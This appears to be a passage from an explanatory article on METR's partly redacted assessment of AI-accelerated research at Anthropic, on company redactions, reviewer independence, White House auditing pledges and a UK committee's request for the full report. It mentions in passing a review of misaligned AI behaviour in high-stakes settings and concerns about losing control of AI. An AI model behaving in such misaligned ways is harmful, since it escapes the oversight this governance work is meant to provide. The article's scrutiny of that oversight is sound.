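| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's rough estimate of 80%, and its finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Figures for the separate stages of training |
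| Progress could speed up further | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" in automating the most important work | Details of the bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts |

The first claim is the best supported. The interval for the index excludes unchanged progress, and the lowest alternative estimate is still above 1. When METR included models from all developers, however, it got a factor of only 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Readers can judge how much this weakens the claim, but they have little basis for assessing the 80% figure, which METR called substantially uncertain even after seeing the hidden evidence.

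In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone with data only on released models could have argued that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. The results Anthropic released for more recent internal models weakened that argument and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the rest.

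METR did not fully control its inquiry. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

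On 10 November, five days after the assessment came out, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### What a reviewer may publish

Companies have removed much less from other reviews. The cuts to METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Sato, answering a reader online for METR, said none of them affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it notes any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

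A company's formal right to redact a review is a poor guide to how much it will remove. In October, Anthropic could veto or redact another METR review, of how its August risk report dealt with misaligned behaviour. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Their review was fairly light, based only on the internal risk report. METR had deeper access for the November assessment, which drew on raw data about how Anthropic trains models. That data was better evidence, but METR was less free to publish it because a competitor would find it much more useful.

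Anthropic has since further limited its own power to redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see nearly everything and publish their reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

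The Ukrainian technology journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that its own risk staff use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

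By contrast, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment. The new terms would make a difference only if the categories are narrow in practice. For instance, a company could argue that estimates of algorithmic progress reveal architecture, even though they are not obviously about it.

Some critics doubt that any such arrangement can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules that accountants must follow. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners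 whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank can't remove its examiners.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, as the dropped check of computing power suggests. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker, because METR has published findings that embarrassed the company, including the verdict in May and the criticism of "less than two". An honest reviewer can be useful without authority, but it can't make the company act on its reports.

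Each additional outside reviewer is another place where secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

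### The pledge to hire auditors

More companies will soon have outside reviewers of some kind. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on deadlines for commitments they had made in a September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

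The pledges are voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish. It also doesn't specify what they may see, whether they may publish, or who can redact their reports. Anthropic already works with three outside evaluators, so it could perhaps meet the December deadline without changing anything. Companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards for technical controls are due, so an auditor that starts promptly may have little to check a company against.

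Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. SaferAI's findings on vague frameworks support this view. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust the investigators' honesty but not their judgement.

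Cotra argues that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from published papers, system cards and risk reports, because it is socially and legally difficult for competitors to exchange detailed information in private. Company researchers told Cotra that they read these documents for practical ideas, but the documents rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. Redactions meant to keep information from the public may therefore also keep it from other companies' safety teams, unless a club such as the Frontier Model Forum passes it on.

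### When to trust a conclusion without its evidence

Suppose that 200 of a hypothetical 1,000 models are dangerous. A careful reviewer clears 95% of the safe models and mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones, so 760 safe models and 20 dangerous ones pass. A reader who knows only that a model passed would then estimate a 3% chance that it is dangerous. If a lax reviewer cleared the same safe models but 60% of the dangerous ones, that chance would be about 14%. Both reviewers may publish the same statement that a model passed, so a reader who can't see the evidence has to judge how reliable the reviewer is.

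A reviewer that has published unfavourable findings about the same company is less likely to be lax. A favourable review is also more credible if the company has no veto over publication. If a company can commission three careful reviews and publish only those it likes, it will have a favourable review to publish for 27% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for a single review, assuming the reviewers make independent mistakes. A reader who sees a favourable review should then put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 6%. By giving up its veto, Anthropic made both favourable and unfavourable reviews more credible.

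A conclusion is also more credible if it goes against the interests of whoever controls the evidence. METR's finding of faster progress partly does, because it brought Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. But the finding also supports Anthropic's calls since September for the industry to slow down, and investors may like the idea that the company's models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic's agreement with METR is therefore only modest evidence that METR is right.

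The best remedy is to have a second reader examine the hidden evidence. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not supply the report or the omitted information, because they were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

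Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December. The argument for sharing in confidence is the stronger one, since showing the material to a non-competitor does commercial harm only if it leaks.

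Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks from a committee of politicians and their staff, and few of them could interpret data on model training. UK AISI already works with the company and has specialists who understand such data. Its staff could read the unredacted report at Anthropic's offices and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.
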